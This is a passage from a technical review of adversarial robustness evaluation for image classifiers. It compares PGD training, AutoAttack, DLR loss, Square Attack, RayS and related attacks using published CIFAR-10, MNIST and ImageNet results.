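At ε = 16, the standard deviation across the PGD-2 runs was 14.00 points, larger than their mean robust accuracy, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. GradAlign, which penalizes non-linearity, tripled the mean and cut the standard deviation to 0.42. At ε = 8, where PGD-2 training was already stable, GradAlign made no useful difference. It thus helped PGD-2 training only where that training was failing, as one would expect if the failure is the same as with FGSM. The pattern recurred on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where GradAlign raised the robust accuracy of PGD-2 training from 14.30% to 31.26% at ε = 12.

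The threshold also depends on details outside the attack. In the 2019 work on local linearization, PGD-2 training collapsed at ε = 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute their success at that ε partly to a different learning-rate schedule and partly to a different way of taking the attack's steps.

He and colleagues likewise report that multi-step training can collapse when the attack uses few steps or large steps. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports the same collapse with ATTA, a method that takes one step per epoch but carries each image's perturbation over to the next epoch, so the steps add up. When the step was too large, accuracy under PGD fell to nearly 0%. At ε = 12 with steps of 15 or 18, training collapsed on the images with the largest gradients but not on those with the smallest.

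Step length may explain some of the results in the table. At ε = 16, PGD-2 moved each pixel by 8 per step, while PGD-10 moved it by 3.2. A step of 8 is also the length of the FGSM step that fails at ε = 8. But two-step training with steps of 8 from a random start reached 48.07% at ε = 8, so long steps do not always cause a collapse.

These results suggest that the risk of collapse grows with ε and with the coarseness of the attack, although an individual run usually either collapses or stays robust. The risk for two-step training falls between those for FGSM and PGD-10. More recent work still concentrates on one-step training. *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as more prevalent there, so it may also occur in multi-step training. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) tests whether techniques from certified training can prevent it.

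The PGD-10 runs in the table showed no sign of collapse, with a standard deviation of only 0.52 points at ε = 16. However, the test attack was a longer version of the training attack, with the same loss and step rule. PGD exposed the weakness of FGSM-trained networks because it searches in a way that FGSM does not, and a 50-step PGD attack has no comparable advantage over a 10-step one. AutoAttack is a more independent test because it includes other kinds of search. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, it typically lowers reported accuracy at ε = 8 by 2 to 3 points. If PGD training has taught these networks to defeat PGD without making them as robust to other attacks, the effect that AutoAttack can detect is much smaller than the drop of 40 points or more in a one-step collapse.

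### Training on stronger attacks

In a milder form of overfitting to the attack, a network would do somewhat better against its training attack than against a longer one. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD-7, scored 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Some of that gap would appear on any network, because a longer search finds more mistakes. If much of the gap came from the training attack's weakness, training on more steps should bring a large gain.

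The gains from adding PGD steps vary. In the table above, going from PGD-2 to PGD-10 at ε = 8 added 1.6 points. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) varied how many further steps PGD takes once it has fooled the network. Beyond about two, robust accuracy levelled off, while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling. *TAET* (2025) found a much larger effect on long-tailed data, where some classes have far more examples than others. Doubling the training attack from 5 to 10 steps raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.77% to 31.17%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.9 points lower than under PGD for the 5-step network and 3.9 points lower for the 10-step one. The weaker training attack therefore produced a less robust network, but PGD did not overestimate that network's robustness by a larger margin.

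Changing the attack's update rule can also affect measured robustness. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) trained networks on a variant that follows the raw gradient instead of its sign. With five attack steps during training, this raised a small convolutional network's robust accuracy by about 16 points. The only test was PGD-10, so some of the gain could reflect a loss surface that PGD searches poorly rather than greater robustness.

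When one-step training avoids collapse, it can match multi-step training even under AutoAttack. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when robustness to PGD-10 drops. It scored 27.15% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and beat a multi-step reference by 0.25 points. The training attack apparently does not have to find the worst perturbation, as long as the loss surface stays smooth enough for its perturbations to remain harmful.

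Training on a long attack also does not guarantee that a short test will measure robustness accurately. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ImageNet networks on PGD-30 at ε = 16 and tested them with targeted PGD attacks of 10 to 2,000 steps, each aimed at a random wrong class. A network trained only on attacked images had 39.2% accuracy at 2,000 steps, and its accuracy had levelled off. One trained on a mixture of attacked and unaltered images had 20.9%, and its accuracy was still falling as the attack lengthened. Xie and Yuille traced the difference to batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from each batch of images. Keeping separate statistics for attacked and unaltered images, without changing the training attack, raised the second network's accuracy to 38.3% and made it level off as well.

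## Stronger gradient attacks and AutoAttack

Longer PGD runs only repeat the kind of search used in training, so researchers have built gradient attacks with a different step rule, loss or goal. These attacks use only the network's outputs and gradients, so if the universality claim is right, they should do little better than PGD. This is mostly true for networks trained with plain PGD, but the attacks do much better than PGD against several networks trained with modified versions of it.

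Unless the text gives another threat set, the accuracies below are for ℓ∞ balls with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ε = 4 on ImageNet and ε = 0.3 on MNIST. For a few CIFAR-10 networks, ε is 7.9 instead of 8.

### Where standard PGD falls short

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step, PGD cannot cross the ball quickly at first and then take smaller steps as it nears a maximum. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes against Mądry's networks and networks trained with TRADES, a popular variant of PGD training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. The loss levelled off early unless the steps were tiny, and tiny steps did not give better final results. The number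 of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

The trouble with cross-entropy lies in its gradient. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, the raw score that the network converts into a probability $p_i$. If $y$ is the correct label, then

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. On an ℓ∞ ball, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can follow even a very small gradient. But when the entries are small enough, computer arithmetic rounds them to zero and PGD stalls.

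A network can become more confident without becoming more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 but changes none of its answers, so the same adversarial examples still fool it. Croce and Hein reversed this effect by dividing the logits of a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 by a constant. Nearly every entry of the original network's gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved very little. Rescaling brought the gradients back, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Without rescaling, even an improved PGD attack on cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images, while a combination of attacks cut it to 40.22%.

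Standard PGD is also untargeted, meaning that it tries to make the correct label less likely, whichever class gains. Cross-entropy pushes up all the wrong classes at once, weighted by their current probabilities, so the search may never concentrate on the one class that would lead to a mistake. A targeted attack aims at one wrong class at a time. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, using their own loss. The targeted runs lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network from 46.03% to 44.28%. On three networks trained with modified schemes, they lowered it by about 12 points.

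PGD can also overestimate the robustness of ordinary networks that nobody designed to resist attacks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identify three causes:

- **Near-zero loss.** This is the vanishing gradient described above. Aiming at the second most likely class makes the loss large again and restores a usable gradient.
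- **Units that switch.** A ReLU passes a gradient only while it is on, and a max-pooling unit passes one only from its largest input. Perturbing the image can change which units are on and which inputs are largest. In one small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step with ε = 8 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and 20.6% of the max-pooling units. Substituting smooth functions when computing the gradient partly corrects for this.
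- **Slow progress.** Some training conditions mean that an attack needs more steps. A network trained with an increasingly heavy penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy against five PGD steps in a Euclidean ball, but less than 0.1% against 100. Starting PGD in a direction where the gradient changes quickly saves some of those steps.

Correcting for these causes can nearly erase an apparent difference in robustness between networks. Under one PGD attack, a CIFAR-10 network 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.14 points more robust, but the corrected attack reduced the difference to 0.41 points. The corrections had little effect on the PGD-trained network, lowering its accuracy from 65.58% to 64.82% at ε = 4, half the radius used in its training. These attacks used only nine gradient computations per run, but they give no sign that the measured robustness from PGD training comes from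 any of the three causes.

### Auto-PGD and the logit-ratio loss

Croce and Hein replaced the fixed step size with one that depends on the search's progress. Their attack, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball. It also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move.

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Its formula places the checkpoints in a 100-step run after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores the ball for a fairly long time before it starts refining its best point.

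Their replacement for cross-entropy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_r-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $r$ is the wrong class with the highest logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits over all classes. The numerator is the logit of $r$ minus the logit of the correct class, so the loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the input. The denominator is also a difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change the ratio.

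Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and the two wrong classes have logits of 3 and 1. The loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If an attack raises the logit of 3 to 4, the loss rises to −0.25. If the attack then raises that logit to 5 and lowers the correct class's logit to 4, the loss rises to +0.25 and the network misclassifies the input.

Multiplying the original logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged, at −200/400 = −0.5. But in the cross-entropy gradient, the weight on the nearest rival becomes about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

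For a targeted attack on class $t$, the loss becomes

$$\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The new denominator is necessary because the target may be the third-ranked class. In that case, the numerator would equal minus the old denominator, and the loss would stay at −1 however close the target's logit came to the true class's logit.

Croce and Hein compared the step rules and losses on 43 networks. The fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while changing the step rule lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. Carlini and Wagner's older loss, which is the numerator of DLR, did almost as well as DLR on average, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse and never more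 than 5 points better.

### Combining four attacks

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, FAB, and Square Attack. Each gradient attack takes 100 steps per run, and the targeted ones run once for each of nine wrong classes. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance, so that nobody could weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, rather than the highest loss within a ball. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current image, so the boundary between the correct class and the target class is approximated as flat. It then moves towards the nearest point on this flat boundary while pulling the search back towards the original image. The attack succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is no larger than ε.

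Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. The resulting accuracy can be lower than under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 44.28% and all four together reduced it to 44.04%, a difference of 24 images out of 10,000. Combining attacks also helps when one fails completely. On one tested network, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

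### Plain PGD training compared with modified schemes

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Its estimate of robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. The exception was a network from the 2019 work on local linearization, where the published evaluation had already used an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps. AutoAttack's estimate was 0.03 points higher than the published one.

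The table below contrasts plain PGD training with modified schemes. The Robustness library is software from Mądry's group that comes with trained networks. Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning and bilateral adversarial training train on perturbed images, but change how they make the perturbations or which labels go with them. The last network, k-winners-take-all, has an activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

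| Network | Unaltered images | Published, under attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain PGD training** | | | | | | | |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Robustness library, CIFAR-10 | 87.03 | 53.29 | 51.72 | 49.32 | 49.81 | 58.12 | 49.25 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
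| Robustness library, ImageNet | 63.4 | 33.38 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| **Other defences, CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51 | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
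| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network by 3.00 points from the 47.04% that Croce and Hein list as its published accuracy. The 2017 paper reports 45.8% under 20-step PGD, which makes the loss about 1.8 points. On either baseline, roughly 95% of the images that withstood PGD also withstood AutoAttack.

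The MNIST network lost 1.12 points, nearly all of them to Square Attack. Adding the three gradient attacks to Square Attack broke only six more images. The ImageNet network's drop appears larger, at 5.8 points, but Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. A later AutoAttack evaluation on 5,000 images measured 29.22% robust accuracy.

The four modified training schemes lost between 23 and 32 points, and a second network trained with the bilateral scheme lost 40, falling from 66.9% to 26.93%. All five had seemed more robust than Mądry's CIFAR-10 network but were actually less robust. Attacks that use cross-entropy loss greatly overestimate the robustness of these networks. Auto-PGD with that loss left the adversarial interpolation network at 71.40%, and AutoAttack then fooled it on about half of the images that survived. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network,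 however, the same Auto-PGD attack came within 0.71 points of AutoAttack.

These results refute the universality claim for neural networks in general, because attacks that use only outputs and gradients found far more mistakes than PGD did. A network can resist PGD and still fail against a gradient attack that uses a different loss. A weaker form of the claim holds for networks trained on PGD itself, where the better attacks lower accuracy by a few percentage points more than PGD does, rather than by dozens.

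AutoAttack is also a more independent check on one-step training. Wong and colleagues trained a network with FGSM from random starts, and its robust accuracy fell from the published 46.06% to 43.21% under AutoAttack. Mądry's network lost a similar amount, so the robustness of Wong's network was not an artefact of testing with PGD.

### What later attacks added

Later results show how much AutoAttack misses. Many are on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack and also records the lowest accuracy known from any valid attack. For 11 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, the lowest accuracy comes from adding a multi-targeted attack like the one Gowal and colleagues used, which makes a separate run for each wrong class. Adding this attack lowered AutoAttack's accuracy estimates by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points.

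Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, had a program choose the attacks. Their method, AutoAE, starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They proved that the ensemble's success rate is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best that any combination of the same candidate attacks could achieve in the same number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the candidates and the network used to build the ensemble, and it does not bound how many adversarial examples all the candidates miss.

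They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ balls and one for Euclidean balls, each using an older network from the Robustness library, and ran them on 45 highly ranked RobustBench networks. The ensembles lowered the best known robust accuracy for 29 networks, but by less than 0.1 points for 22 of those. Accuracy fell more on the five ImageNet networks, by 0.18 to 1.44 points. It fell by 3.28 points on one CIFAR-10 network trained for a Euclidean ball, although none of the other 14 Euclidean networks changed by more than 0.04. If that isolated result is right, AutoAttack can still fail to find adversarial examples for several per cent of images on an adversarially trained network.

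*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) changes how target classes are chosen. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, even on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. MALT treats the network as almost linear and ranks classes by both the size of the score gap and how quickly it closes as the image changes. It runs five times as fast as AutoAttack and breaks every image that AutoAttack does, plus a few more. In RobustBench's listings for two CIFAR-100 networks, MALT lowers the accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% and from 38.83% to 38.77%, which is one image and six images out of 10,000.

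Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, returned to the loss. Their probability-margin loss is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct one:

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}}=\max_{i\neq y}p_i-p_y$$

The loss's gradient is a weighted mixture of the untargeted cross-entropy gradient and one aimed at the leading wrong class. Like cross-entropy, the loss becomes flat when the network is extremely confident. But on all 29 adversarially trained models tested, attacks using it reduced accuracy more than attacks using cross-entropy, DLR or the plain logit margin. The full attack first optimizes one of the two probabilities alone, then the difference between them. On ten leading CIFAR-10 models, it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack in about 3% of the running time.

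Xie and colleagues then added 16 other attacks one after another. On the highest-ranked of the ten models, accuracy was 73.98% under 100 steps of ordinary PGD, 71.10% under AutoAttack, and 71.00% under all 17 attacks together. Across that model and eight of the others, accuracy under the 17 attacks was 2.3 to 3.1 points lower than under ordinary PGD but only 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack. Most of the later additions broke no further images.

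The exception was the tenth model, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. The 17 attacks lowered its accuracy by a further 0.99 points after AutoAttack and by 7.9 points after PGD. New attacks seem to cause more additional errors in models with unusual designs.

Liu and colleagues also report that an ensemble tailored to the leading CIFAR-10 network of the time cut the network's accuracy to 46.3%, about 20 points lower than their general ensemble did. This figure is probably an error. The tailored ensemble used four familiar types of attack: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a multi-targeted attack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and FAB. Xie and colleagues' 17 attacks include close relatives of all four, yet they left the same network at 66.52% accuracy.

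More recent results support the same conclusion. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, another targeted attack, matches AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues combined attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful perturbation. They scored each ensemble over a range of radii, with 100% meaning that it did as well as their entire pool of attacks at every radius. Their largest ℓ∞ ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of 13 networks that they had not used to choose the attacks.

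The three exceptions were the Robustness library's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and another adversarially trained ImageNet network. All the scores were close, with AutoAttack between 98.3% and 99.7% and the new ensemble between 99.1% and 99.9%. The new ensemble, from 2026, did slightly worse than AutoAttack, from 2020, on the two networks closest to Mądry's original recipe.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, gave 1% of the training images a wrong label, trained a network on PGD perturbations, and then searched for perturbations that would restore the original label. They succeeded on 91.10% of the images whose wrong label the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. However, they had chosen images likely to lie near a decision boundary, and the rest of the training data contradicts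 the wrong labels. Their result shows that robustness can vary widely between images, but it does not lower the robustness estimate for ordinary test images.

### Current standings

For plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, estimated robust accuracy has nearly stopped falling. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the lowest known accuracy for Mądry's network, the figure AutoAttack produced in 2020. The leaderboard misses some later results, and it still lists 68.06% for the mixed model whose accuracy Xie and colleagues reduced to 67.07%. Stronger evidence comes from the many newer attacks that have lowered accuracy on comparable networks by only about a tenth of a point. The ImageNet estimate is a little less settled, since AutoAE lowered the accuracy of the Robustness library's network from 29.22% to 28.86%.

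Better training has changed the leaderboard rankings far more than better attacks have. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model was a large network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. Its accuracy was 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, almost 30 points above Mądry's network, which ranked 79th. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson's network first. But the leaderboard may be missing newer work, because *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models there, the latest from 2024.

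RobustBench describes the leader as adversarially trained but does not list the attack that each entry trained on. The usual recipe is still PGD training or a close variant such as TRADES, with about ten PGD steps per batch. The most visible change was in scale. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images, while most of the other leading entries used between 20 and 50 million. AutoAttack still broke about 20% of the test images that the leader classified correctly without an attack, so even the best network is far from withstanding every attack in the threat set.

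The second-placed entry, MeanSparse, shows that AutoAttack alone cannot establish a ranking. It takes the leader's trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal values. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. Another attack was adapted to the added operation and used a smooth substitute for it when computing gradients. This attack reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. Another entry, which adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused perturbations made for the original network.

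### Blind spots that gradient attacks share

Tiny gains from each new attack would be strong evidence that few adversarial examples remain, but only if the attacks failed independently. Suppose 100 images have adversarial examples and each of two attacks succeeds on 95 of those images. If the attacks fail independently, the chance that both miss a given image is 0.25%, so together they should succeed on nearly all 100. If both miss the same five, the second attack adds nothing, even though five vulnerable images remain. Shared failures are likely because most of the attacks above follow gradients of the same outputs, and many are variants of PGD.

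The scores used to compare attacks have the same limitation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, the framework that Scionis and colleagues built on. The true smallest perturbation is unknown, so AttackBench compares each attack with the best result from all the attacks tested. An attack can therefore score 100% even if every attack tested misses an adversarial example.

Where exact verification is feasible, it can show that attacks still overestimate robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a small MNIST network trained for provable robustness at ε = 0.4. Accuracy was 54.96% under ordinary PGD and 54.09% after they corrected for the causes of overestimation they had identified, but exact verification showed that the true figure was 52.40%. Their attack was weaker than AutoAttack, so the remaining 1.69 points do not measure what AutoAttack would miss, but they do show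 that fixing the known causes of failure can still leave some error. For Mądry's much larger CIFAR-10 network, a certified lower bound near 44% would rule out a large gap, but verifiers can only prove a far lower bound.

Two losses can give the same result and still overestimate robustness, as they did for Mądry's MNIST network. Auto-PGD left accuracy at 90.57% with both cross-entropy and the targeted DLR loss, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56%.

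## Attacks that use no gradients

An attacker who sees a network's gradients can always ignore them, so a search that uses only the outputs should have no advantage over the best gradient attack. If such a search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, PGD's search is poor. That result would also count against the universality claim, because Mądry and colleagues expected robustness to PGD to be an even stronger guarantee against "zero order" attackers, who can evaluate the network but get no gradients.

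An attack that uses no gradients has less information, but it can still succeed where a gradient-based attack fails, because a gradient describes the loss only in an infinitesimally small neighbourhood of the current image. If the loss is flat there and rises sharply a little further out, the gradient is zero, but an attacker who tries a larger change will notice the rise. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to check whether PGD training had produced a subtle form of gradient masking.

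Gradient-free attackers differ in what they can see. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute network and tries it on the target. A score-based attacker sees the target's score for every class, and a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label.

### Transfer attacks

Transfer attacks can expose gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It scored 95.1% against FGSM images computed from its own gradients, but 53.7% against FGSM images made for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Its own gradients were therefore less useful for finding its mistakes than the other network's gradients.

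Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network showed no such reversal. Its accuracy was 50.0% under seven-step PGD computed on its own gradients, 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on an ordinary network, just below the 87.3% on unaltered images. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts was 89.3% when the attack was computed on the network itself and 95.7% when it was computed on a copy.

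These results rule out only a severe kind of masking, because transfer depends on how similar the two networks are. Uesato and colleagues tested an ImageNet defence that cleans each image with an autoencoder before classifying it. Its accuracy was 75% at ε = 2 against images transferred from the undefended classifier, but 0% when they ran PGD on the whole system. Mądry and colleagues also found that perturbations transfer less well between larger networks and between networks trained on stronger attacks. It is therefore unsurprising when a transfer attack fails on a PGD-trained network, whether or not PGD has missed adversarial examples.

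### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attacker can query the target itself and estimate its gradient. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992. Let $J$ be the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one, so that $J$ is negative when the network makes a mistake. At each step, SPSA draws $n$ random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

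$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+cv_i)-J(x-cv_i)}{2c}\,v_i$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Each term measures how much $J$ changes when every pixel moves at once, and the average approximates the gradient. The attack then takes a step that lowers $J$ and projects the result back into the threat set, as PGD does.

Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 of these estimates per step for up to 100 steps. This cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence whose gradients vanish, from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Their PGD-trained network, however, kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on 0.2% of images, or two of the 1,000 tested. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD for a more robust CIFAR-10 network. The two attacks reached similar losses on most images.

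Uesato and colleagues call their result "far from conclusive", and SPSA's design is one reason for caution. With a small $c$, SPSA estimates the same gradient that PGD computes exactly, so both attacks stall if the loss is flat over distances longer than $c$. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) note in *Square Attack* that gradient masking often defeats attacks based on finite differences too.

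### Square Attack

Square Attack avoids estimating a gradient at all. It searches among perturbations that change almost every pixel by the full ε, as successful ℓ∞ attacks usually do:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each either ε brighter or ε darker in each colour channel, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. In each colour channel, add either 2ε or −2ε to all the pixels in the square, then clip them back into the threat set. Each of these pixels ends up at one edge of its allowed range.
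3. Query the network. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

On MNIST, Andriushchenko and colleagues shrank the squares from 25 pixels across to 2. A single update can move a pixel by 0.6, whereas each PGD step in Mądry and colleagues' training moved it by 0.01. The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters each read a small square patch. Square Attack needed 73 queries on average against an ordinary ImageNet network, compared with 339 for changing the same number of scattered pixels.

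Square Attack can also succeed against networks known to mask gradients. On the MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing, a single run reduced accuracy to 6.1%, while PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce it to 4.1%.

In Croce and Hein's tests, a single Square Attack run of 5,000 queries lowered the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.56%, while Auto-PGD lowered it to 90.57%. Five restarts with the untargeted DLR loss brought Auto-PGD's figure down only to 89.75%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 88.25% with 50 Square Attack runs of 20,000 queries.

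Croce and Hein got the same result on the other MNIST networks they tested, which were trained with various methods. Square Attack lowered accuracy below the published figure on all nine. On eight of them it also beat every gradient attack in the ensemble, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points, and on the ninth it tied with the best of them at zero. It lowered accuracy below the published figure on only eight of the 40 networks trained on other datasets.

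These results refute the universality claim for Mądry's own MNIST network, though by only about two points. They also suggest that the network's gradients mainly slow PGD down rather than stop it. With 5,000 queries, Square Attack came within 0.4 points of Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD, which used up to 1.8 million gradient steps per image.

Mądry's CIFAR-10 network gave the opposite result. Its accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 44.28% under the best gradient attack, so gradients are useful to an attacker here.

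### Attacks that see only the label

A decision-based attacker gets less information, because it sees only the predicted label, and a small change to the image usually doesn't change the label. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, where it changes. Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind, takes a random walk near that boundary, looking for a misclassified image close to the original.

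Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, replaced the random walk with a search over directions. In each direction, every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, so the direction is just a list of signs. The attack looks for the direction in which the label changes soonest:

1. Start with every sign positive and the best distance set to infinity.
2. Flip the signs of one block of pixels. Query the network at the best distance so far along the new direction. If the label is still correct, drop the direction.
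3. If the label is wrong, use binary search to find where along the direction it changes. If that distance is shorter, keep it along with the new direction.
4. Move on to the next block. After going through all of them, cut the image into blocks half the size and continue.

The attack succeeds if the change to each pixel at the boundary is no more than ε. Most of its efficiency comes from the single query in step 2. A binary search of ten queries narrows the range of possible distances by a factor of about 1,000, and RayS runs it only on directions that pass the step 2 query. That query can miss a mistake if the label changes and then changes back before the best distance found so far.

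RayS searches only the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, but there are far too many to try them all. Chen and Gu prove that a simpler version, which flips one sign at a time, eventually reaches a local optimum, a direction that no single flip improves. RayS can therefore get stuck as PGD can, though not necessarily in the same places.

Chen and Gu ran RayS, which uses only the model's predicted label, on several recent defences whose designers had reported record robustness. Accuracy was up to 28 percentage points lower than under PGD. RayS thus exposed large errors in published evaluations, as AutoAttack did for the modified training schemes.

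### Pixel thresholds on MNIST

The likely reason for PGD's trouble on MNIST is the brightness thresholds that the network's first layer applies to single pixels. Mądry and colleagues found them in both of the networks that they trained from different random weights. Each filter in use computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

for a single pixel $x$. The output is zero until the pixel's brightness passes $\beta/\alpha$.

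Suppose this threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.3. A pixel that starts at 0.1 can reach at most 0.4, so no allowed perturbation of it affects the filter. This robustness is real, and it covers much of an MNIST image because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

The attacker can, however, raise a pixel from 0.3 to 0.6 and switch the filter on. The filter's gradient is zero everywhere below 0.5, and PGD's random start places the pixel above 0.5 only one time in six. Otherwise, PGD gets no gradient from this filter to move the pixel. If a successful attack needs 20 such pixels above the threshold, a random start puts them all there about three times in $10^{16}$. Square Attack can set a patch of them to 0.6 in one update. The same filter can therefore protect some pixels while only masking the gradients of others.

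*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an ordinary MNIST network becomes about as robust as Mądry's if every pixel is first rounded to black or white, which supports the view that thresholding accounts for much of that network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues built the features of their trained network into a new one by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image. The kind of threshold may explain the difference, since rounding discards small changes to both bright and dark pixels, while a ReLU passes on any change above its threshold.

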